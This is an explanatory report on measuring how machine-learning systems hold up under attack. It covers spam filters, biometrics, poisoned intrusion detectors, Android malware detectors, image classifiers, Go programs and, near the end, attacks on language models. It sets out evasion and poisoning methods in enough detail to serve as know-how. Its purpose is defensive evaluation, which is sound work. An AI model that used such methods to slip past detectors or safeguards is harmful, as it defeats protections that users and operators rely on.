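$$p(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y, \text{altered})\,P(\text{altered} \mid y) + p(x \mid y, \text{unaltered})\,P(\text{unaltered} \mid y).$$

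Cross-validation measures performance on the second term alone, so it effectively assumes that the attacker never alters anything. The first term depends on the finished filter, so the developer has to simulate it.

Collected mail contains old attacks, but spammers aimed those at earlier filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, therefore recommend simulating the attacker's next move before the filter goes into use. Simulation cannot cover attacks nobody has thought of, but it should force attackers to spend more time and skill finding a new weakness.

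### Building the attacked test set

The procedure of Biggio and colleagues starts by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal might be to get malicious inputs accepted, shut out legitimate users or extract private information, and the attacker may target one particular victim or anyone. The attacker's knowledge has five parts: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the classifier uses), the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback from sending inputs to the system. Capability covers whether the attacker can change the training data or only later inputs, how many inputs of each class they can change, which features they can alter, and by how much.

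In the spam study, the attacker wants as much spam as possible to get through and knows every weight in the filter. The attacker can alter every spam message but no legitimate ones, and can hide or insert up to $n_{\max}$ words per message.

The tester then assumes that the attacker acts rationally and works out the best attack. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the word's weight. The attacker wants the altered message $x'$ with the lowest score:

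$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i x'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le n_{\max}.$$

Changing a word moves the score by the size of that word's weight, regardless of the other changes, so the attacker should start with the words whose weights are largest in absolute value. The attacker goes through the words in that order, hiding those that count towards spam and inserting missing ones that count towards legitimate mail, and stops after $n_{\max}$ changes.

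The tester replaces each spam message in the test set with its altered version, leaves the legitimate mail unchanged, and measures the filter's performance in the usual way. The tester repeats this for increasing values of $n_{\max}$, starting from zero, and plots the results to get the security evaluation curve. Cross-validation can still supply the original training and test sets, which the tester then modifies.

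Biggio and colleagues applied this to eight filters. They took the first 20,000 emails of a public collection in chronological order, trained the filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the rest. Four filters were support vector machines (SVMs) and four used logistic regression, another standard method for learning linear classifiers. The four filters in each group used 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words respectively. They measured performance by the area under the curve of spam caught against legitimate mail wrongly flagged, up to the point where a filter flags 10% of legitimate mail. They ignored higher rates because losing a legitimate email does much more harm than letting spam through.

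All eight filters performed very similarly on unaltered mail, so comparing them on that mail alone would have given the developer no reason to prefer one. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates. The logistic regression filter with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. This may be because it spreads its weight over more words, as filter B does, although the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse. Every filter let all the spam through once the attacker could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words.

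These results come from changing the lists of words that the filters received, without rewriting any emails. An advertisement with 50 misspelled or irrelevant words might no longer sell anything, so the right-hand end of the curve may describe attacks no spammer would bother with. Differences between the filters under weaker attacks matter more to someone choosing one.

### A copied fingerprint and poisoned traffic

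The same procedure works for systems that do not read text. Biggio and colleagues tested a system that identifies people by both face and fingerprint. It scores how well each matches the stored record, and accepts the person if the two scores are sufficiently more likely to come from the genuine user than from an impostor. Designers commonly believed that an impostor would have to copy both the face and the fingerprint to be accepted.

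The data came from 517 people, each with one pair of genuine scores and 516 pairs of impostor scores. To simulate a copied fingerprint, the researchers replaced an impostor's fingerprint score with the targeted user's and left the face score unchanged. They simulated copied faces in the same way. At a threshold where the system accepted 90% of genuine users, it accepted one impostor in a thousand without any copying, about one in ten with a copied face, and about seven in ten with a copied fingerprint.

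Biggio and colleagues conclude that the combined system is no more secure than a system using only one of the two traits, but the comparison depends on which trait is copied. A fingerprint-only system that accepts 90% of genuine users would also accept 90% of perfect copies, so adding the face check stops some of these impostors. But it also lets attackers try a copied face, which would be useless against a system that checks only fingerprints. The simulation assumed perfect copies, which the researchers admit may be too pessimistic, so acceptance rates could be lower with real fakes.

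Their third study concerns poisoning, so the horizontal axis shows the share of the training data that the attacker controls. An intrusion detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs from it. It retrains regularly on recent traffic, where an attacker can plant packets that make later intrusions look normal. The detector in the study measured only how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in a packet. An attacker could therefore shuffle an intrusive packet's bytes to make it harmless without changing the detector's measurements.

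The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets from one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious samples. They compared two values of a setting, γ, that controls how closely the detector follows individual training examples. Without poisoning, the detector performed slightly better with γ = 0.5 than with γ = 0.01. With about 1% of the training data poisoned, γ = 0.5 was already worse, and its performance kept falling as the poisoned share increased. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until that share passed 30%.

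The high setting builds a narrow peak around every training example, including the planted ones, so anything that resembles a planted packet counts as normal. The low setting averages over a wider area, where legitimate traffic outweighs the planted packets. One per cent of the training set is only about 200 packets, or roughly one for each malicious sample in the test.

The steep curve is stronger evidence than the flat one, because one successful attack is enough to show that γ = 0.5 is fragile. The flat curve shows only that γ = 0.01 resisted this attack, by an attacker who did not know the detector's parameters or adapt to them. A better attack on γ = 0.01 might need much less than 30%.

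### Spreading the weight

Filter B is harder to beat than filter A because no single word matters much. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, built an Android malware detector on this principle. They started from Drebin, a detector that can run on the phone. Drebin examines an app without running it and records which features from a long list the app has, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a call to a sensitive system function. A linear SVM then adds up the weights of these features.

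Suppose an attacker changes $K$ features. Write $|w_{(1)}|, |w_{(2)}|, \dots$ for the sizes of the weights, from largest to smallest. The average fall in the score per change is then limited by

$$\frac{\text{fall in score}}{K} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_{(k)}| \;\le\; |w_{(1)}|.$$

The largest weight therefore limits how much the attacker can gain from each change. Filters A and B both have a total weight of 10, but one change gains the attacker at most 5 against A and at most 1 against B. Demontis and colleagues trained their SVM in the usual way but capped the size of each weight, so the training algorithm had to spread the evidence over many features.

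The researchers used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, and averaged the results over ten random splits. In each split, they trained on 30,000 apps and set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps. The attacker knew all the weights. Changing two features cut the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%, while the SVM with limited weights fell to that rate only after fifteen changes. The researchers call this an improvement of about ten times, though 15 divided by 2 is 7.5. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in the limited-weight SVM. On unaltered apps, the limited-weight SVM caught only slightly less malware.

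Making fifteen changes is also more than fifteen times as hard as making one. An attacker can safely add a permission request or a piece of code that never runs, and requests for unneeded permissions were among the most useful changes against the standard SVM. Removing a feature is riskier because the malware may need it. In the simulation, the attacker could remove features from the code but not from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. As in the spam study, the attack changed the feature lists and did not produce working malware for each case.

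An attack's success depends less on how much it changes than on whether it changes the features a detector uses. Demontis and colleagues also tested malware that they had put through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from copying. The tool altered the code extensively, but every detector in the comparison still caught at least 90% of the malware, because DexGuard was not designed to evade them and left intact many of the features they use.

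Spreading weight evenly across features does not help once an attacker changes enough of them. In another attack, the researchers made malicious apps imitate harmless ones without using the detector's weights. This took more changes, but eventually the feature lists of malicious and harmless apps became almost the same, so no learning algorithm could separate them. The developer would then have to find features that are harder to fake.

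### Two ways to compute a curve

The spam and Android detectors are linear, so the tester can calculate the best attack directly. For a neural network, the tester usually has to search for it. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks that follow a model's gradients, describes two kinds of search. A fixed-budget attack searches for the change within a given budget that pushes the model most strongly towards a wrong answer. Each run gives one point on the curve, so the tester repeats the attack for other budgets. A minimum-norm attack searches, for each input, for the smallest change that causes an error. This is harder, but one run gives the whole curve. If $d_i$ is the smallest successful change found for input $i$, the height of the curve at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs with $d_i > \varepsilon$.

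The two spam filters give a small example. Take 100 spam messages that all contain filter A's two heavy words. Forty of them contain all ten of filter B's words, thirty contain eight, twenty contain six and ten contain five. Every message needs two changes to get past filter A. To get past filter B, the four groups need six, four, two and one. Counting the messages that need more than a given number of changes produces both curves:

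| Words the spammer may hide | Spam caught by filter A | Spam caught by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 0% | 70% |
| 3 | 0% | 70% |
| 4 | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

The smallest changes computed for these filters are exact. For a neural network, the search may miss the smallest change, so the measured curve is only an upper bound on the true curve.

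Testers can measure robustness more accurately by running several attacks and keeping the smallest change that fools the model on each input. An attack that does well on one image may do badly on another, so a combination can find smaller changes than any single attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Running every attack at full length takes a lot of computation, so they developed a method that adds attacks step by step, choosing whichever one brings the curve closest to the frontier for the computation it takes.

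They tested their combinations on 13 defended image classifiers against AutoAttack, the usual standard, which runs a fixed series of four attacks. Under the ℓ2 norm, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 passes through the model, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. But the frontier is only the best result from the attacks in the collection. If all of them miss the same weakness, a combination can reach the frontier and still overestimate the model's robustness.

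### Reading a curve

The curve starts at the clean result on the left. Its slope shows how much performance the model loses with each increase in attack strength, and the point of collapse is where performance reaches zero. Filter A stays at 100% until it collapses at two changes, while filter B starts to lose messages at one change but does not collapse until six.

A single number from the curve can obscure such differences. Filter A is better if the spammer can hide only one word, but it is useless if the spammer can hide two. The curves of real image classifiers can also cross, so Scionis and colleagues object to ranking models at one budget.

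The area under the curve covers all budgets at once. It equals the average smallest change that causes an error:

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is again the distance from input $i$ to the nearest error. The formula holds because input $i$ adds $1/n$ to the height of the curve until the budget reaches $r_i$, and nothing after that. In the table, the area is 2 for filter A and 4.1 for filter B, which are also the average numbers of words that the spammer must hide.

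*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes two common definitions of robustness, and both can be read from the curve of accuracy against attack budget. The first is the worst-case loss at a given budget. If the loss counts errors, this is the gap between the curve and 100% at that budget. The second is the average or median size of the smallest change that causes an error. The average is the area under the curve, and the median is the budget at which the curve falls to 50%. A few inputs that are very hard to attack can make the average high even when most are easy, so the area is no substitute for looking at the curve.

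Biggio and Roli show a case where testing at several attack strengths matters. They describe the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which had learned to recognise 28 objects. One version of the system rejected images that were too unlike its training examples. This caused some additional mistakes on ordinary images and helped only against small changes. With larger changes, the altered images resembled, to the network, genuine examples of the wrong object, although a person could still recognise the right one. A test at a single, small attack strength would have made the rejection method seem effective.

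### Checking the attack

A curve depends on the attack as well as the model, and a weak attack can reverse a comparison. Suppose the spammer does not know the weights, starts with a message containing all ten words, and hides them in random order. Filter A fails only when both heavy words are hidden. After six changes, there is a one in three chance that both are, so filter A still catches two thirds of such messages, while filter B catches none. Filter A looks much better under this attack, though a spammer who knew the weights could defeat it with only two changes.

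Some weak attacks produce an accuracy curve that rises as the budget grows. True worst-case accuracy never rises, so a rise means the attack missed an error at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. The tester can correct this by reusing the change that caused the error at the smaller budget. A curve built from the smallest change found to cause an error for each input cannot rise.

A rise can also come from the scoring rule. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers that can refuse to answer. They set the refusal threshold so that the classifiers refused 10% of unaltered images, and they counted a refusal as an error on an unaltered image but as a success on an attacked one. With this scoring, a curve can jump by up to ten percentage points between zero and the smallest attack budget even if every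 answer stays the same.

Accuracy must fall to zero if the attack budget is large enough because, as Sotgiu and colleagues point out, an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace an image with one from another class. If accuracy levels off above zero as the budget grows, the attack is probably missing some of the model's errors.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image with pixel values from 0 to 1 into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give only one answer to that grey image, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. A reported robust accuracy of 40% at this budget must therefore be wrong, whatever the model is. With a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so a classifier that recognises at least one image from each of two classes has a robust accuracy of zero.

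Sotgiu and colleagues had to design their own attack to get a reliable curve. An ordinary attack might push an image into a region where the classifier refuses to answer, which would count as a success for the defence. Their attack lowers the score of the right class and raises that of the closest wrong class, without treating refusal as one of the wrong classes. It also tries a range of step sizes to avoid getting stuck. Under this attack, the defence broke down at large budgets, but it did better than an earlier method that looked only at the network's last layer, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

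A curve that falls to zero accuracy can still be wrong at lower attack strengths. The attack might succeed only when it can replace the whole image, and miss all the smaller changes that would also cause errors. Many published defences looked robust only because the attacks on them were weak, and this check would not catch all of them.

The check also doesn't apply when there are features the attacker can't change. Suppose a third spam filter gives a weight of 5 to the link that the spammer wants people to click. The spammer can hide every suspicious word but has to keep the link, so the score remains at 0.5 or more. This filter's curve would stay at 100% under the best possible attack that only hides words.

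### What the horizontal axis leaves out

The horizontal axis usually measures one kind of change, as if equal amounts were equally difficult to make. In the Android study, adding a permission request and removing a system call both count as one changed feature, although the second can break the malware. For images, the axis depends on the norm used to measure the change. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model may resist small changes to all pixels but be weak against large changes to a few. They argue for separate curves under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and note that existing benchmarks do not cover ℓ0 or ℓ1.

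The numbers on the axis may also mean little outside one experiment. In the iCub example, changes became barely visible at an ℓ2 distance of about 150 to 200. But Biggio and Roli point out that such distances depend on image size, so a change of the same distance could be conspicuous in a smaller image.

Carlini and colleagues consider norm-based limits a poor match for real attacks, but still recommend testing with them. A model that fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though passing does not show that it will withstand them.

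Each curve assumes one level of attacker knowledge, which the axis also does not show. The Android detectors lost performance more slowly when the attacker had to imitate harmless apps than when they knew the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows how a defence works, because a developer cannot rely on keeping it secret. Small secrets, such as a random number, can be acceptable if the developer can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system.

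The curve does not show how likely each attack strength is. For the intrusion detector, Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the developer thinks an attacker could not realistically poison more than 1% of the training data. To judge that, the developer needs to know who can send traffic to the network and how much of that traffic is used for retraining.

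## Do more accurate or more capable models resist attack better?

Measuring a security evaluation curve takes far more work than testing accuracy, so most people choosing a model have only its accuracy or, for a chatbot, its scores on tests of general ability. They could still choose safely if the models that do best on ordinary tests were also the hardest to attack. Researchers have now attacked enough models in the same way to check whether this is true.

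### Accurate models without a defence

Image classifiers with ordinary training usually differ little in robustness, because nearly all of them fail completely at the standard attack budgets. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network classified 91.61% of the test images correctly. When Durgule attacked all 10,000 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, taking 20 steps from each of three random starting points, its accuracy fell to 0%.

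Durgule also adversarially trained two networks of the same design, giving equal weight to clean and attacked images. The training attacks had a budget of 0.1 for one network and 0.2 for the other.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

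At budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, the networks rank in exactly the opposite order by clean accuracy and by robust accuracy. Three small networks on one dataset can't show how often this happens. The robust accuracies of zero are certain, but a stronger attack might lower the others.

Undefended models differ in how large a change it takes to fool them. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 models that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The models dated from 2012 to 2017, and their accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%. The best attacks succeeded on nearly every image against every model, so the researchers compared the sizes of the changes. They started with the same 1,000 photographs for each model, left out those it already got wrong, and altered the rest to try to make the model choose a random wrong class.

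From these results they fitted a formula for the average ℓ∞ change:

$$\text{change} = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(\text{error rate}).$$

AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the rush into deep learning, has an error rate of 43.1%, which gives a change of about 0.038. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18, has an error rate of 17.3%, which gives 0.011, less than a third as much. Su and colleagues concluded that designers had sacrificed robustness by pursuing accuracy alone.

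The formula is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 models, the ones that no other model beat on both accuracy and robustness. Choosing models this way guarantees a trade-off, because any model that was both less accurate and less robust than another was left out. The formula also reaches zero at an error rate of about 12%, which would mean that a model could be fooled on images it gets right without any change to them. ImageNet models have since passed 90% accuracy, so the trend cannot have continued.

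The other models fit this pattern less well. A small network, MobileNet-0.50, was about as accurate as AlexNet (59.1% against 56.9%), but it was among the easiest of the 18 to attack, while AlexNet was the hardest. Within three families of networks, the deeper versions, which were mostly more accurate, needed slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool them. Su and colleagues found that a network's design mattered more than its size, and design seems to have mattered more than accuracy too.

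They also tested the images made for each model on the other 17. Images made for the two VGG networks often fooled all the others, but images made for most other models mainly fooled closely related ones. So how well a model resists an attacker who cannot see inside it depends partly on which substitute model the attacker uses to make the images.

### Defended models side by side

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It tests each model with AutoAttack, and lowers the score when someone reports a more successful attack. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had 98 defended models and, for comparison, one with ordinary training. The leader came seventh on clean accuracy. These are the seven models with the highest clean accuracy:

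| Model or defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing, which mixes two networks | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS, which also mixes two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Jacobian adversarial regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 64.20% |
| Training on decision boundary dynamics | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| The leader, trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

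Clean accuracy differs by only about 1.6 percentage points between the top and bottom of this table, while robust accuracy ranges from zero to nearly 74%. A buyer who knew only the clean accuracy would have no reason to avoid the two models that fail under attack.

Two networks further down the leaderboard are even closer in clean accuracy. One has 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% robust accuracy. The other, trained with a published defence called ClusTR, has 91.03% and 0.00%. They differ by seven images in 10,000 on the ordinary test and by more than 6,500 under attack. So a published defence doesn't show that a model resists attack either.

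Scores are lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the RobustBench leader has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for the model with the highest AutoAttack score. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so a better model may exist that nobody has submitted.

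### When accuracy and robustness rise together

Among models with defences that work, the more accurate ones tend to be more robust. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench average 93.5% clean accuracy, while those ranked 41st to 50th average 87.7%.

Larger networks and more training data help with both. RobustBench has four networks of different sizes that one group of researchers trained by the same method, each with a million synthetic images:

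| Network, smallest first | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |

The last increase in size added a little robust accuracy and no clean accuracy. Extra training images had a larger effect in an earlier project, where they raised a WideResNet-70-16's clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

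ImageNet models show the same pattern. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks that their developers had trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. All four were tested on the same 1,000 photographs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
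| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 59% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |

The first two columns are partly linked by definition, because an image that a model gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. The last column removes that effect by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy, and it still rises. But the networks differ in more than accuracy, since the two best are more than twice the size of the others and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule.

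So clean accuracy can help a buyer compare models with similar, working defences. But the buyer has to attack the models to know that the defences work, and those attacks already measure robust accuracy.

### What the defences cost in accuracy

The defended models improved together, but they are still less accurate than the best undefended ones. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models for the same tasks, both those with the best published results and those with the same or a similar design.

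| Task and attack | Defended models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to similar network | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The best ordinary model is more accurate than every defended model on all of the four, so anyone who picks the most accurate published model will get one without a defence.

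Bunzel attributes the gap between a defended model and a similar ordinary network to adversarial training alone, but the two also differ in other ways. The figures for ordinary networks come from published results with their own training methods, and some of the defended models learned from millions of extra images. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published figure for the same design and used one for a related design. For instance, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which probably makes the gap look too small. The ImageNet comparison is the most convincing, since all 30 networks have an exact match.

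Defending a model against attack now sacrifices less clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) than it used to. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published defended models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. A leaderboard cannot show how much further the loss could shrink, and the theorems on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness address that question only for simplified data.

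### Rankings that change with the attack

RobustBench's figures are not enough for a buyer, because each comes from one norm and one attack budget. For example, Durgule's network with a training budget of 0.1 did nearly as well as its rival when the attacker's budget was also 0.1, but got only 835 of 10,000 images right when the attacker's budget doubled.

Scionis and colleagues tested how much such choices affect rankings. They attacked 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They also ranked the models by AutoAttack score at a range of budgets. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

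Rankings can exaggerate small differences. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 65% is about 1.5 percentage points, so closely matched models could swap places by chance. The differences between norms are far too large to be due to chance. Here are six of the CIFAR-10 models, with the labels Scionis and colleagues gave them and their AutoAttack results at the standard budgets.

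| Model | Norm of the attacks used in training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Each model does best, or close to best, against the kind of attack it was trained against. C6 classifies two thirds of the images correctly when the attacker may change every pixel slightly (ℓ∞), but fewer than one in ten when the attacker may make larger changes to fewer pixels. C16 ranks first of all 20 models against attacks that change only a few pixels, but gets nothing right under ℓ∞. Training against three norms at once made C9's results more even, but C11, trained against ℓ2 alone, scores higher in all three columns.

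ImageNet results give some support to the idea of a generally robust model, since three networks from the same project rank near the top under all four norms. But networks that perform similarly under one norm can differ widely under another. Two other networks keep 45.2% and 46.0% under ℓ∞ but 8.6% and 36.0% under ℓ1.

### Ranking by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose to avoid choosing a budget by scoring the area under each curve. They first imagine an ideal model that, on each image, is as hard to fool as the best model in the collection. A real model's score is its own area divided by the ideal model's area. They call this the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). Since the area equals the average smallest change that causes an error, the index is

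$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i r_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_g r_i(g)},$$

where $r_i(f)$ is the smallest change found that fools model $f$ on image $i$, and the maximum runs over all the models.

The two small spam filters from earlier show how this score works. On the 100 test messages, a spammer has to hide an average of 2 words to beat filter A and 4.1 to beat filter B. Filter B is harder to beat on 70 messages, filter A is harder on 10, and they tie on the other 20. Taking the higher word count for each message gives an average of 4.2. Dividing each filter's average by 4.2 gives a score of 48% for filter A and 98% for filter B.

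C6 ranks first among the CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, with a score of 87.7%, but on the same index it ranks 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. C19 scores 83.7% under ℓ∞, even though it keeps more accuracy than C6 at the standard budget (67.8% against 66.5%). C6 must therefore do better at other budgets, probably larger ones. C19 is the better choice for someone who expects attacks at the standard budget, despite its lower rank.

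The index still involves a choice of budget, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one that defeats the last image, including budgets so large that they may alter what a picture shows. Scionis and colleagues accept part of this, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. They also point out that the scores depend on which models are in the collection. Adding a model could change all the scores, but the older models would stay in the same order because every model's area is divided by the same number.

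The scores also depend on the attacks, which all follow a model's gradients. A defence that only makes the gradients useless could therefore appear more robust than it is. With these attacks, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the model in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm.

More computation can only lower a model's curve, so a developer can sometimes reject a model early. Under ℓ∞, C9's curve after 4,000 passes was already below C6's after 12,000 at every budget, so C9 could be rejected without running the rest of the attacks. If C9's curve had been higher, that would not have shown that C9 was more robust, because its lead might have disappeared under a longer attack.

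### Inputs beyond small changes

All these scores are for altered versions of ordinary test images, but an attacker may be free to submit other kinds of input. Reznik and colleagues tested their four ImageNet networks on such inputs. They chose eight classes, such as lions and race cars, and searched the inputs of an image generator to find pictures that two networks confidently put in different classes. The search was black-box, meaning it used only the networks' outputs.

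This produced 1,008 pictures, and 60 people each chose between the two classes for 168 of them. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time. Each network's answer matched the person's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

The average is low by design. The two networks disagree on every picture, so exactly one of them matches whichever class a person picks, and the average has to be about 50%. The comparison between networks is more informative. None did clearly better than the others, and Swin-L showed no visible advantage over ResNet-101 despite having 20 percentage points more robust accuracy. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, they found a weak match with human judgement only for the two convolutional networks.

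A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a participant's answer 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So the networks had learned some of what people see, but their robustness scores had not shown how much they still differed from people.

### Changes that nobody aims at the model

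Clean accuracy is a much better guide when the inputs change without an attacker. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on their original test data and on data from a changed source, including satellite images, wildlife photographs, and new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most cases, accuracy on the changed data rose almost in a straight line with accuracy on the original data. The models were often less accurate on the changed data, but their ranking usually stayed about the same.

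The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for tissue samples from different hospitals and for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues later reported real datasets on which the relationship was negative.

Still, the usual result is compatible with the results under attack. A new camera changes the pictures in the same way for every model, so a model that has learned the task better will often handle them better, but an attacker looks for one particular model's errors.

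### Skill in the game of Go

KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person, is a good test of whether superhuman skill removes such errors, because it learned by playing against a strong opponent, itself. A game program's rating is much like clean accuracy, since it reflects results against opponents that mostly were not built to beat that program.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same approach also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

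Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

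### Larger language models

Language models come in many sizes, so researchers can test the effect of scale more directly. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied models with about ten million to twelve billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Without a specific defence, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Size helped much more after adversarial training, to which larger models responded better. The results for image classifiers were similar. Larger networks made a working defence stronger, but ordinary training left even accurate networks vulnerable.

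Giving a model more time to reason may help without such training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that the success rate of many attacks they tried on the company's reasoning models fell towards zero as the models used more computation on each answer. There were exceptions, particularly where the rules about what the model should refuse were ambiguous. The result also covers only the attacks the researchers chose, and an attacker can use more computation too.

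Rankings of language models depend on the form of the attack, much as rankings of image classifiers depend on the norm. In 2026 Cisco tested 15 commercial models and found that they ranked differently under single-message attacks than under attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one ranking to the other. A company whose chatbot answers one question at a time could reasonably choose a different model from a company whose customers can keep talking to the chatbot.

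## What happens when reported robustness is attacked again

A robust accuracy of 65% on a leaderboard means that the model still classified 65% of the test inputs correctly after a tester had attacked all of them. The errors on the other 35% are certain, since anyone can give the model the same inputs and see the wrong answers. The correct answers are weaker evidence, because the attack may have missed a permitted change that would cause an error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one method that works, while a developer has to show that no method can. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

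### Several attacks on the same inputs

Suppose a model gets all five test inputs right without an attack, and a tester then runs three attacks on it. The table shows its answers under attack.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Right under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | no |
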